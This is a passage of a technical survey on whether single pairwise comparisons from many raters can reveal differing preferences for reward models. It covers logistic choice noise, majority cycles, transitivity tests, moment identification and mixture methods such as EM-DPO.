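A beats B for 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 of the 105, or two thirds. B beats C for 40 + 24 + 6 = 70, also two thirds, and A beats C for 40 + 24 + 20 = 84, or 80%. These shares equal the logistic probabilities. With one answer per rater, the likelihood of any dataset is a product of these probabilities, so the two readings fit equally well no matter how many answers are collected. Yet τ for A against B is 0 on the first reading and 0.89 on the second.

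Asking each rater all three questions would distinguish the readings. About 18% of the noisy raters would choose in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, while none of the consistent raters would.

Economists deliberately use the same choice models to describe differences between people and noise in one person's choices. He and Natenzon (2024), for example, apply one model to the market shares of cars, where the randomness represents different tastes among consistent buyers, and to a single person's imprecise decisions. Because the formula is the same in both cases, a good fit to market shares cannot show whether the randomness comes from different tastes or imprecise decisions.

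Even if a developer knew that raters were perfectly consistent, the splits would not determine which rankings the raters held. Every pair splits evenly if half the raters rank ABC and half CBA, and also if half rank BAC and half CAB. A developer looking for a compromise answer would want everyone's middle choice, which is B in the first population and A in the second. *Randomized collective choices* (2025), a study of how groups can choose on the basis of such shares, notes that several distributions of preferences may generate the same shares even when the theory allows only certain rankings.

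### Locating raters on a line or a map

Rankings of unrelated options have little structure to exploit. Single comparisons may reveal more if the options have known features and raters prefer options near their own ideal. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak, 2024) studies this case with one answer per rater. In its model, each rater is a point in the same space as the options and always picks the nearer option, without noise, so the only unknown is where the raters are.

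The problem has a solution if the options differ in only one feature, such as length. The share of raters who pick the shorter answer is then the share whose ideal length is below the midpoint between the two options. Suppose three questions have midpoints of 100, 200 and 300 words, and 20%, 60% and 90% of raters pick the shorter answer. Then 20% of ideals are below 100 words, 40% are between 100 and 200, 30% are between 200 and 300, and 10% are above 300. More questions give finer intervals, and more raters per question give more accurate shares.

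This works because the model has no noise. If each rater's ideal length varied from one answer to the next, the same subtraction would recover a distribution that combined this variation with the differences between raters. Raters who all had the same average ideal, but varied around it, would look like raters with different fixed ideals.

With two or more features, the solution is no longer unique even without noise. Tatli and colleagues give an example in which three questions correspond to three lines that divide a plane into seven regions. Raters split 50/50 on the first and third questions and are unanimous on the second. With these answers, half the raters could be in region 1 and half in region 3, or half in region 2 and half in region 7.

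Suppose the two features are length and formality. The first question separates raters who want long answers from those who want short ones, and the third separates those who want formal answers from those who want casual ones. The second question's line runs diagonally, and all raters are on the same side of it. In one population, half the raters want long formal answers and half want short casual ones. In the other, half want long casual answers and half want short formal ones. The splits are identical for the two populations, because they measure how many raters have each preference but not which preferences go together. A developer who trained one model for each half of the population would need a different pair of models in each case.

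Counting equations shows that the problem is general. Three splits and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% give four equations for seven unknown shares. Ten questions give 11 equations for as many as 56 unknown shares, because ten lines can divide a plane into that many regions. Assuming that raters occupy only a few regions doesn't generally solve the problem, since each population in the example occupies just two.

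Some cases are still solvable. If raters are unanimous on two of the three questions, they are all in regions that differ only on the third, so the split on that question gives the share of raters in each region. A well-chosen extra question would also separate the two populations in the example, though it would create new regions with the same problem. By a standard theorem of probability, the splits along every possible line would completely determine a noiseless population. Extra questions don't help in Ge and colleagues' counterexample, where raters have weights instead of ideal points and every possible question splits evenly.

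When the shares are not identified, the splits still limit them. If 70% want long answers and 60% want formal ones, the share who want both is between 30% and 60%. Tatli and colleagues derive limits of this kind for every region. To get a single estimate, they also assume that neighboring regions contain similar numbers of raters, adjusted for the regions' sizes. This is reasonable if tastes vary smoothly, but it would be a poor guide to a population split into two tight camps, the case where a developer would most want the answer.

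### When majorities go in a circle

Unlike the splits discussed so far, some sets of splits rule out certain explanations. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle although no rater's do, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

A majority cycle, in which majorities choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, rules out a single shared utility function with symmetric noise. Noise is symmetric here if it is equally likely to favor either option, so the option with the higher utility wins at least half the time. If raters shared one utility function, the majority for A over B would mean that A had the higher utility. Likewise, B's utility would exceed C's, and C's would exceed A's, which is impossible. The argument holds for any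 symmetric noise, even if it is much larger for some pairs than for others.

Stricter tests of a shared utility need stronger assumptions about the noise. Suppose 60% of raters pick A over B and 80% pick B over C. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) distinguish three conditions on the share who pick A over C. Weak transitivity requires more than 50%, moderate transitivity more than 60%, and strong transitivity more than 80%. The logistic rule with a shared utility requires 86%. If the share were 75%, the logistic rule would be wrong, but the raters could still share a utility function and find A and C hard to compare. When the form of the noise is unknown, only a failure of weak transitivity is evidence against a shared utility.

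One person's choices can also form a cycle, so a cycle doesn't prove that raters differ. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and meets a student at whichever of two offered places is closer to that day's building. Over many weeks she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

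If a population of such advisers all had the same timetable and each was asked once on a random day, their answers would produce a majority cycle. But they would all have the same average answer to each question over the week, so τ would be 0. Their variation is not symmetric noise around one utility, because their ranking of all three places changes from day to day.

Raters could also share a rule that produces circular choices. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and colleagues (2016) consider a fund manager who compares portfolios two at a time and picks the one more likely to bring the higher return. Portfolio A beats B with probability 2/3, as does B against C, and C beats A with probability 5/9. Everyone who followed this rule would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even with no differences between people and no noise. Raters who pick whichever chatbot answer is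 better on more criteria could make circular choices in the same way.

The absence of a cycle also doesn't show that raters agree. The normal taste shifts described earlier never produce a cycle, even if all the variation comes from taste, because the option with the higher average utility always wins the majority. The rankings behind the logistic rule don't produce one either.

In small samples, near-even splits can also form cycles by chance. If raters guess on all three pairs in a triple and an odd number judge each pair, the eight possible combinations of majorities are equally likely and two are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would look cyclic. A developer who searched thousands of triples would find many meaningless cycles.

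### Testing for consistent rankers

A second test asks whether raters who each follow a fixed ranking could have produced the splits. Suppose 90% pick A over B and 90% pick B over C. If all raters are consistent, at most 10% rank B above A and at most 10% rank C above B. Everyone else ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so at least 80% must pick A over C. If only 70% do, some answers did not come from a consistent ranking. In general, consistent rankers must satisfy the triangle inequality:

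P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The same must hold for every ordering of every three options. Five options give 20 distinct inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues note that, for up to five options, if the splits satisfy all of these inequalities, some population of consistent rankers could have produced those splits. With more than five options, the splits must also meet further conditions.

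The cycle test and the triangle test look for different things, and splits can fail either one without failing the other:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Rules out a shared utility with symmetric noise? | Rules out consistent rankers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 80% | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the logistic example, which passes both tests because both of its readings are possible.

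Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle test to 107 sets of group data from earlier studies, many of which had set out to find circular preferences. The observed splits broke the test's conditions in 12 sets, but the departure was statistically significant at the 5% level in only four. Chance would produce about five such departures if every population consisted of consistent rankers. Regenwetter and colleagues put limited weight on this result because participants in some studies could change earlier choices, so their answers may not have been independent. Still, consistent people with different tastes could account for nearly all of these data.

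That is much weaker than showing that the participants were consistent. Purely noisy raters who share a utility function and follow the logistic rule would always pass the test, because a population of consistent rankers can produce the same choice proportions. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, makes a related objection with two invented sets of 100 responses to three questions. In one, 33 responses follow the ranking ABC, 33 follow CAB and 34 follow BCA. In the other, 66 responses are circular in one direction and 34 in the opposite direction. The splits are almost the same, about 66%, 66% and 34%, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality, although every response in the first set is consistent and every response in the second is circular.

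In another of Birnbaum's invented datasets, 79.5% pick A over B, 60% pick B over C and 59.5% pick C over A. These splits form a majority cycle but narrowly satisfy the triangle inequality, so they could come from consistent raters with different tastes. A mixture of four rankings reproduces them closely, as does a population in which every rater has the same circular preference and answers wrongly 21% of the time on the first question and 41% of the time on the other two.

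Both tests can therefore reject a particular account of the raters but can't establish it, and even a rejection depends on the account's assumptions. If the noise is unrestricted, no set of splits can prove that raters differ, because identical raters who answered each question at random in the observed proportions would produce the same splits. Proving that there is noise requires assuming at least some consistency from raters, since otherwise each rater could have firm answers that together fit no ranking.

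The tests also need votes on all three pairs among the same three options. A dataset with only two answers to each prompt contains no such triples, so a developer who wanted to run either test would first have to collect more comparisons.

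## What single comparisons reveal when the noise is assumed logistic

Most reward models rest on the logistic choice rule, which fixes both the shape and the size of the noise. If utility is also linear, a rater's weights β determine how often that rater picks A:

P(a rater with weights β picks A) = L(β·x), where L(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here x is the feature difference between the answers, and β·x is the utility difference. Rater heterogeneity is the spread of β across the population, and the curve L describes the choice noise. Under these assumptions, single comparisons are far more informative than they would be if the noise could take any form, but they still reveal nothing about one kind of disagreement.

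### Opposed types

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a short example. Half the raters have weights β, and the other half have the exact opposite, −β. Because L(−t) = 1 − L(t), the choice probability on every question is

½ L(β·x) + ½ L(−β·x) = ½

Whatever the value of β, camps for and against long answers produce the same data as camps for and against tables. A population with β = 0, in which everyone guesses, also produces the same data. Unlike in Ge and colleagues' similar counterexample, the raters' choices here are noisy. The developer knows exactly how noisy they are but still can't tell the two pairs of camps apart.

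Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a simulation with three artificial personalities, each a set of weights on five personality traits. Of the simulated users, 30% had the first personality, 30% had its exact opposite, and 40% had an unrelated one. Each user saw one pair of phrases like "act wild and crazy" and chose between them by the logistic rule. The researchers then applied EM-DPO, their method for sorting users into hidden types and training a language model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best of the resulting models agreed with only 51.5% and 55.0% of choices, barely above chance, compared with 65.1% for the third. Models trained with knowledge of each user's true type reached 76%, 77% and 71%. The opposed users made up 60% of the population, but their combined choices split evenly on every comparison, so nearly all the information in the data was about the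 other 40%.

### Why only odd moments matter

The opposed types cancel because of a symmetry in the logistic curve. L(t) equals one half plus an odd function, meaning a function that changes sign when t does. For small t,

L(t) = ½ + t/4 − t³/48 + t⁵/480 − …

and apart from the constant, every term has an odd power. Suppose the answers differ in a single feature, such as length. Averaging over raters then gives the choice probability:

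P(x) = ½ + E[β]·x/4 − E[β³]·x³/48 + E[β⁵]·x⁵/480 − …

E is the average over the population, and E[βᵏ] is the k-th moment of the weights. A developer who knew P(x) for every small x could calculate all the odd moments. The variance of the weights is E[β²] − E[β]², but E[β²] doesn't appear in the formula.

The slope of P at x = 0 is E[β]/4, so four times the slope gives the average weight. If 51% of raters pick an answer that is 0.05 units longer, the slope is (0.51 − 0.50)/0.05 = 0.2 and the average weight on length is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The third moment comes from how the curve bends as the difference grows.

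With several features, the same expansion gives the average of any product of an odd number of weights, such as E[β₁β₂²], but not the averages of products of an even number. The covariance between two weights requires E[β₁β₂], so we generally can't tell from the data whether raters who care more about accuracy also tend to like long answers.

Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, reached this result while studying how consumers choose products. The title refers to choices among three or more options. For two options, they found that the even derivatives of the logistic curve vanish at zero, and they needed an extra assumption, that a rater's weights on different features are statistically independent. The missing moments then follow by division:

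E[β₂²] = E[β₁β₂²] / E[β₁]

Both quantities on the right are odd moments, so we can estimate them from the data. But the division fails if the weights are all symmetric around zero, because raters then split evenly on every question and both quantities are 0. Independence is also a strong assumption, since someone who wants thorough answers probably likes both length and detail.

### What the cancellation leaves open

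We can work out exactly what the odd moments determine. Suppose two populations, F and G, produce the same split on every question, so that all their odd moments agree. Mix F in equal parts with the mirror image of G, in which every rater's weights have the opposite sign. Then mix G with the mirror image of F in the same way. Changing the signs reverses the odd moments and leaves the even ones alone, so the odd moments of both mixtures are 0, and their even moments are the averages of F's and G's. The mixtures therefore agree on every moment. If weights are bounded, or extreme weights are as rare as in a bell curve, the moments determine the distribution, so the mixtures are identical. For every type β, this means

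F's share at β + G's share at −β = G's share at β + F's share at −β

and rearranging gives

F's share at β − F's share at −β = G's share at β − G's share at −β

We call this difference the type's lead over its opposite. Single comparisons identify every type's lead but nothing else about how weights are distributed, because any two populations with the same leads produce the same splits.

The ambiguity is therefore confined to raters who cancel out. Removing the leads leaves only types matched by an equal number of raters of the opposite type, and raters who have zero weights and guess. The size of this remainder is identified, because it is 100% minus the sum of the positive leads, but its makeup isn't. If no type coexists with its opposite, everything is identified, because each positive lead is that type's share and any remainder consists of guessers.

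Consider a population in which 90% of raters have weights β and 10% have −β. Its choice probability is

0.9 L(β·x) + 0.1 (1 − L(β·x)) = 0.1 + 0.8 L(β·x)

In a second population, 80% have weights β and 20% guess:

0.8 L(β·x) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.8 L(β·x)

The two populations give the same split of answers on every possible question. In both, the option β favors leads by 80 percentage points, and the answers of 20% of raters cancel out. Those raters are two camps of 10% with opposite preferences in the first population, and are guessing in the second. A developer might want to serve a dissenting 10%, but would have no reason to serve raters who guess.

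The 20% could also disagree about something else. If 80% of raters have weights β, 10% love tables and 10% hate them just as much, the splits are again the same, even on questions about tables.

Assuming logistic noise at least rules out a population in which all raters have the same weights. The table compares the two populations with a third in which every rater has weights 0.8β. All three have the same average weights.

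| Utility difference for a rater with weights β | 90/10 or 80/20 population | Everyone at 0.8β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.8% |

For small differences, only the average weights matter and the columns nearly match. For large differences, identical raters become almost unanimous, while agreement in the mixed populations never exceeds 90%.

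The leads also limit persistent disagreement. For a utility difference of 2, τ is 0.21 in the 90/10 population and 0.09 in the 80/20 population. If the remaining 20% were two camps with extremely firm and opposite views, τ would approach 0.29, so τ lies between 0.09 and 0.29. Without the logistic rule, the same 80.5% split would allow any τ from 0 to 0.63. The variance of the weights also has a lower limit, but it has no upper limit because the canceling camps can hold views of any strength.

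Near-opposites are almost as hard to detect as exact opposites, which may be rare. Suppose answers differ in one feature, and 90% of raters have a weight of 1 on it and 10% have a weight of −0.9. Neither type has an exact opposite, so unlimited data would identify both. But this population's splits never differ by more than 0.24 percentage points from those of a population with 80% at 1 and 20% guessing. Even if every rater answered the most informative question, it would take about 120,000 answers to distinguish a gap that small from sampling error.

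### Choices without noise

The cancellation also occurs without logistic noise. *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2012) studies a linear model. In its simplest version, raters always pick the answer with the higher utility. Multiplying all of a rater's weights by 10 wouldn't change any answer, so only their direction matters. With two features, each rater is a point on a circle, and a question is a line through the center that separates those who pick A from those who pick B. Two raters at opposite points are always on different sides of the line, so together they add one vote for each answer.

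Gautier and Kitamura split the density f of raters into an odd and an even part:

odd part at β = (f(β) − f(−β)) / 2

even part at β = (f(β) + f(−β)) / 2

The splits determine the odd part, which is half of each type's lead, but reveal nothing about the even part.

Knowing the sign of one weight solves the problem. Economists can often assume that nobody prefers to pay more, so every buyer has a negative weight on price. Someone with the opposite weights to any buyer would have a positive weight on price, so no such buyer exists. The density f is then twice its odd part where that part is positive, and zero elsewhere.

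For chatbots, accuracy is the natural candidate for a feature that every rater weights positively. But a rater who can't spot errors has a weight of zero on it, and one who enjoys flattery may prefer a pleasant falsehood. The assumption is even harder to justify for the features inside a working reward model, because nobody knows which sign to expect. Gautier and Kitamura note that the data can contradict the assumption. If every rater had a positive weight on accuracy, the positive leads would add up to 100%. In the 90/10 example they add up to 80%, so the assumption would fail, though the developer still couldn't tell whether opponents or guessers were responsible.

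*Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (Gautier and Le Pennec, 2011) needs only the weaker condition that no type coexists with its opposite. For example, three groups of raters clustered 120 degrees apart on the circle never answer a question unanimously, so no weight or combination of weights has the same sign for everyone. But no group is opposite another, so we can still infer each group's size from how the answers split.

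Whether this condition is plausible depends on how many features the model includes. If length were the only feature and raters liked or disliked it to varying degrees, many types would have opposites. If the model also included accuracy, tone and formatting, a rater's opposite would need the reverse preference on every feature, and few people want answers that are wrong, rude and badly formatted.

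More features make estimation much harder, however. Gautier and Kitamura warn that small errors in the splits can cause large errors in the estimated distribution. In favorable conditions, their method's error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1))

where N is the number of raters, s measures how smooth the distribution is, and d is the number of weights, including one that represents noise. For s = 2 and two features plus noise, halving the error takes about 23 times as many raters. With ten features plus noise, it takes about 5,800 times as many. An ordinary average needs only four times as many. Gautier and Le Pennec prove that no method can do substantially better. So even where this kind of identification holds, nobody could use it to map the tastes of raters over the 4,096 features of a reward model unless they assumed much more about the distribution.

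### Recovering the average rater

The average weights are much easier to estimate. Opposed types cancel in the average just as they do in the data, so they don't interfere with the estimate. In the 90/10 example, both populations have average weights of 0.8β.

Ge and colleagues show how to recover the average from one noiseless answer per rater. They give each rater weights of length 1 and ask each one a question whose feature difference q, also of length 1, points in a random direction. Imagine a rater whose weights point north. This rater picks the first answer whenever q points into the northern half of the space. The eastward and westward parts of those questions cancel on average, leaving an arrow that points north. Averaging over all raters and questions gives

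average of P(q)·q over all directions = c × average weights

where P(q) is the share who pick the first answer and c depends only on the number of features. In practice, the developer adds up the feature differences from every comparison that the first answer won, then divides by the number of raters and by c.

The number of raters needed is proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable error. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 with 4,096 features takes about 410,000 raters. A popular website could get that many, but not the number needed to map the full distribution. Ge and colleagues extend the result to logistic choices, where the constant c is smaller because noisy answers carry a weaker signal.

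With linear utility, the average weights are enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to determine how unequal the utilities are. Ge and colleagues use their counterexample of opposed types to prove that one comparison per rater does not identify the second moment of the weights. An answer whose features line up with β pleases half the raters and displeases the other half, while an answer at right angles to β leaves everyone close to neutral. Both answers have an average utility of zero, and the developer can't tell which is divisive.

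### Other shapes of noise

All the logistic results depend on knowing the noise distribution. Suppose every rater has the same weights β but gets distracted on one question in five and guesses at random. Each rater then picks A with probability 0.1 + 0.8 L(β·x), which is the same curve as for the 90/10 and 80/20 populations. A developer who trusted the logistic rule would conclude that τ was at least 0.09 for a utility difference of 2, when it was actually 0. More single comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the curves match on every question.

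This is plausible, since people do click through some questions without reading them. The remaining 20% therefore has three possible explanations: opposed camps, raters who always guess, and attentive raters who sometimes guess. Only opposed camps would reflect a disagreement about what the model should do.

Other mistakes about the noise would be detectable in principle. Suppose all raters have the same positive weight on a feature, but their noise follows Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one. If the developer measures the feature in units of that noise and matches the slope and the cubic term of the logistic expansion, the estimated moments are E[β] = 1.60 and E[β³] = 3.19. But 1.60 cubed is about 4.1, and the average cube of nonnegative weights can't be smaller than the cube of their average. The developer would have to conclude that some raters dislike a feature that everyone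 likes. Unlimited data would reveal the error, because no population of logistic raters reproduces a normal curve exactly, but with realistic amounts of data the developer could mistake it for a small group of dissenters.

The logistic rule also assumes that every rater has the same amount of noise. A rater with weights β and twice the usual noise therefore looks like one with weights β/2, which affects even the average. If 40% of raters appear to have a weight of +1 on length and 60% appear to have −0.5, the average is +0.1, which favors longer answers. But if the 60% care just as much about length and answer more hastily, the average favors the minority's preference only because the minority reads more carefully. Ge and colleagues' logistic result avoids this problem by assuming that all raters have weight vectors of the same norm. Differences in the direction of these vectors are more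 reliable evidence of taste, because noise does not change how a rater trades accuracy against length.

Gautier and Kitamura's full model allows for unknown noise by including a feature that equals 1 in every comparison. The weight on that feature absorbs the rater's noise at that moment. The noise can have any shape and can even be related to the rater's tastes, as long as its distribution doesn't depend on the question. Without assuming the noise is logistic, a developer can then recover the joint distribution of noise and weights, up to scale, if the questions vary enough and no combination of noise and weights occurs alongside its opposite.

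### Utility that isn't linear

Opposite preferences cancel even when utility isn't linear. For any utility function u, if half of raters have u and the other half have −u, every comparison splits evenly.

The positive results require linearity, or something similar, because it connects the answers to different questions. If nothing connects the prompts and each has only two answers, then for each prompt some utility difference shared by all raters fits the split exactly (1.42 for an 80.5% split, for example), so the logistic rule alone cannot show that raters differ.

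The table of splits shows the same problem. The mixed populations stood out because their votes leveled off at 90% as the difference grew. But if the feature is length, identical raters could produce a similar pattern, because a tenth paragraph adds less value than a second. The developer would have to model that effect correctly before treating the leveling off as evidence of guessers or opponents.

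Comparing more answers to the same prompt can partly replace linearity. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider two types of rater who follow the logistic rule, each type with its own utility for every answer. Five answers give ten splits and nine unknowns: four utility differences for each type and one population share. They prove that with at least five answers, the splits determine all the unknowns for almost every pair of types, even when nobody knows which rater made which comparison.

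"Almost every" here means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible values. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes this generic identifiability from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. The 90/10 and 80/20 populations are among the exceptions, since both consist of two types and produce the same splits. The theorem assumes exactly two types and known splits for every pair of options, but many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the question of identification with more general utility functions.

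### Too little variation in the questions

In theory, very small feature differences are enough for the logistic results. Bajari and colleagues use only the derivatives of P at x = 0, so it is enough for the features to vary continuously near zero. In practice, questions with such small differences are the least informative. To tell the 80/20 population from the identical raters in the table, a developer would need about 1.8 million votes at a utility difference of 0.5, but only about 70 at a difference of 4.

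If answers differ only in whether they contain a table, the data consist of one number, the share of raters who choose the answer with the table. A share of 68.5% could mean that everyone has a weight of 0.78 on tables, or that 80% have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. Even the average weight is unknown, because a table is either present or absent, so there is no slope to measure as the feature varies. In 2009, Bajari and colleagues knew of no work on identifying a distribution of weights for present-or-absent features.

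When two features always change together, only the combined effect of their weights can be estimated. For example, if every longer answer is also more formal, raters who like length and raters who like formality make the same choices. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that developers can construct a comparison with a feature difference in any direction. That assumption may be optimistic when both answers come from the same language model and resemble each other.

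Gautier and Kitamura's approach is the most demanding, because the feature differences must cover all possible values, however large. It allows an on-off feature if every rater gives that feature the same weight and another feature, on which all raters agree, varies widely. But this assumes that raters don't disagree about the on-off feature, and that disagreement may be what the developer wants to study.

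### Raters who pick their own questions

Finally, a rater's type must not affect which prompts the rater sees. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that this holds because developers assign prompts to raters at random. Their identification theorem also requires that a rater's type not affect which answers the rater sees, since the feature difference depends on both the prompt and the answers. Random assignment is realistic for paid raters but not for visitors to Chatbot Arena, who type their own prompts.

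Suppose half of users have a weight of +1 on length and half have −1. If everyone saw the same mix of questions, the votes on every comparison would split evenly. But suppose users who like length mostly ask for essays, where answers differ by 2 units, and the others mostly ask for facts, where answers differ by 0.5. If users who like length cast 90% of the votes on essays and 10% of the votes on facts, the longer answer wins 80.5% of the time on essays and 40.2% of the time on facts. A developer who assumed that questions were randomly assigned to users would conclude that people dislike slightly longer answers and love much longer ones, although no user has that preference.

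In this example, selection reveals hidden disagreement, but in a misleading form. Selection can also hide disagreement. If users who want long answers only ask for essays, and users who want short answers only ask for facts, the votes on each kind of prompt will look nearly unanimous. The developer might conclude that everyone wants long essays and short factual answers, and would be wrong about what each group would choose on the other kind of prompt.

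Gautier and Kitamura describe a remedy that economists call an instrument, which is something that changes the questions people see but is unrelated to their tastes. On a site that picks the two competing models at random, the choice of models could serve as an instrument, because some models write longer answers than others whatever the user asks. But their method works only if the random choice of models produces the full range of feature differences by itself, and the models' typical answers probably don't differ that much.

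## Mixture and hierarchical models fitted to pooled comparisons

A mixture or hierarchical model produces estimates even when the data don't identify them. When each rater gives only one comparison, the estimates depend partly on the comparisons and partly on the model's assumptions or starting values, and the output doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Sorting raters into types

EM-DPO, the method that Chidambaram and colleagues tested on artificial personalities, assumes K hidden types of rater and trains a language model for each. A type's utility for an answer depends on how much more likely that type's model is to write the answer than the starting model is. The logistic choice rule converts these utilities into choice probabilities.

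Training uses expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for fitting mixtures that repeats two steps. The E-step works out how likely each rater is to belong to each type, given the rater's answers and the current estimates. By Bayes' rule,

P(type k | answers) = share of k × P(answers | type k) / (sum of the same product over all types)

If a rater gave several answers, P(answers | type k) is the product of the probabilities of each answer under type k. The M-step sets each type's share to the average posterior probability of that type across all raters. It then retrains each type's model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each comparison by the posterior probability that its rater belongs to that type.

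Take a rater with one answer. Suppose EM currently estimates that 90% of raters have weights β and 10% have −β, and this rater picks B on a question where β favors A by a utility difference of 4. Someone with weights β would pick B 1.8% of the time, and someone with −β would pick it 98.2% of the time. The posterior probability that the rater has weights −β is

0.1 × 0.982 / (0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.018) = 0.86

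One answer raises the probability that this rater is a dissenter from 10% to 86%. But the earlier population, in which 80% of raters have weights β and 20% guess, fits the same votes. If that population is the true one, the same answer gives an 87% probability that the rater is guessing. At a utility difference of 8, both probabilities are 99.7%.

Both models can be this confident because each posterior is calculated by assuming a population, and describes only where one rater falls within it. The posteriors can't help a developer choose between the populations, because their likelihoods are equal for any dataset.

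EM can return its own starting values. Suppose raters split evenly on every question, and EM starts with two equally common types, with weights +w and −w on length. If a rater picked an answer one unit longer than the other, the posterior probability that the rater belongs to the first type is L(w), where L is the logistic function. When EM refits the first type, the longer answer is chosen in a weighted share L(w) of these comparisons, and the weight that best fits this share is w. The types also remain equally common, so EM stays at its starting values. Starting from w = 1 gives this rater a posterior of 73%, and starting from w = 3 gives 95%, but the likelihood is the same.

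The starting point therefore matters a lot. If the types' models began as identical copies with equal shares, every type would get the same posterior probability and the copies would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a clustering of users and warn that EM is sensitive to this choice and may get stuck.

### A test on simulated survey respondents

In their test on opinion data, Chidambaram and colleagues linked 32 answers to each user, which makes the types much easier to find. If two types prefer opposite answers to every question, each by a utility of 1, then 32 answers typically give odds of more than a million to 1 in favor of a user's true type. The test therefore provides little evidence of how EM-DPO would perform with only one comparison per user.

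The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. The researchers simulated 1,500 users for training and 400 for testing, of whom 15% were British, 20% Indonesian, 30% Mexican and 35% Pakistani. For each question, they drew a user's preferred answer from the distribution for that user's country and picked another option at random as the rejected one. For example, a simulated Mexican user had an 84% probability of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers.

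The table shows how often each method's models favored the answer users chose. For methods that train several models, the table gives the result for the best model in each country.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Simple clustering, one model per cluster | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
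| One model per country, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO is more accurate than the pooled fit for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Weighted by the countries' shares, its accuracy is 74.2%, compared with 73.9% for the pooled fit. Even knowing every user's country raises accuracy only to 74.8%, so a mixture could gain little. If each figure is based on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the training settings, its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

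EM-DPO does better on reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one. Its margins exceed the pooled fit's in all four countries, and also those of the models trained with known countries. It seems unlikely that EM-DPO found hidden structure within countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. All simulated users from a country draw their answers from the same distribution, so the data contain no lasting differences between them. For Indonesia, EM-DPO had a larger margin than the pooled fit (1.47 against 1.14) but lower accuracy, which looks more like overconfidence.

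The developer also has to choose the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues chose it using a validation set with extensive information about a small group of users. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of types grew. Margins suggested four types both for the four countries and for the personality simulation, which contained only three types.

### When the splits identify a mixture of two types

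Mixtures are easier to identify when the comparisons cover several answers to the same prompt. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with at least five answers, the splits identify almost every mixture of two logistic types. They rewrite the splits as polynomial equations and use algebra software to check one numerical case. In that case, 30% of raters give the five answers scores (exponentials of utilities) of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the rest give them 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. The equations have exactly two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with the types' labels swapped. Zhang and colleagues then use algebraic geometry to extend the result to all other cases except a set of zero volume.

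That set includes populations split equally between two opposed types. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two populations. In the first, half the raters like answers 1 and 2, and the other half dislike both just as strongly. In the second, half like answer 1 and dislike answer 2, and the other half feel the reverse. Everyone is neutral about the remaining answers. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so the splits can't show whether the people who like answer 1 also like answer 2.

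The theorem and the counterexample are therefore compatible, but in practice it matters how close real populations come to the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues think developers can reasonably assume that they won't meet one. That would be reasonable if the two types' utilities were unrelated, but a controversial subject can easily produce two groups of similar size that want nearly opposite things. The gap between the votes and an even split is then roughly proportional to how far the groups are from exact opposition. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of raters needed to tell what the groups want.

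Zhang and colleagues leave open how many comparisons a practical method would need.

### Tastes that follow a normal curve

A hierarchical model avoids choosing a number of types by assuming a shape for the whole distribution. Suppose answers differ in one feature, length, and raters' weights on it follow a normal curve with mean m and variance s². Single comparisons with logistic noise reveal only the odd moments of the weights. For a normal curve, the first two of these are

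E[β] = m

E[β³] = m³ + 3ms²

and solving for the variance gives

s² = (E[β³] − m³) / (3m)

If the votes imply a mean m of 0.8 and a third moment of 2.912, then s² = (2.912 − 0.512) / 2.4 = 1. If m is 0, all the odd moments are 0 whatever the variance, and the formula divides zero by zero. When m is small, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the third moment. An error of 0.3 in the third moment changes the estimate of s² by 0.125 when m is 0.8, but by 1 when m is 0.1.

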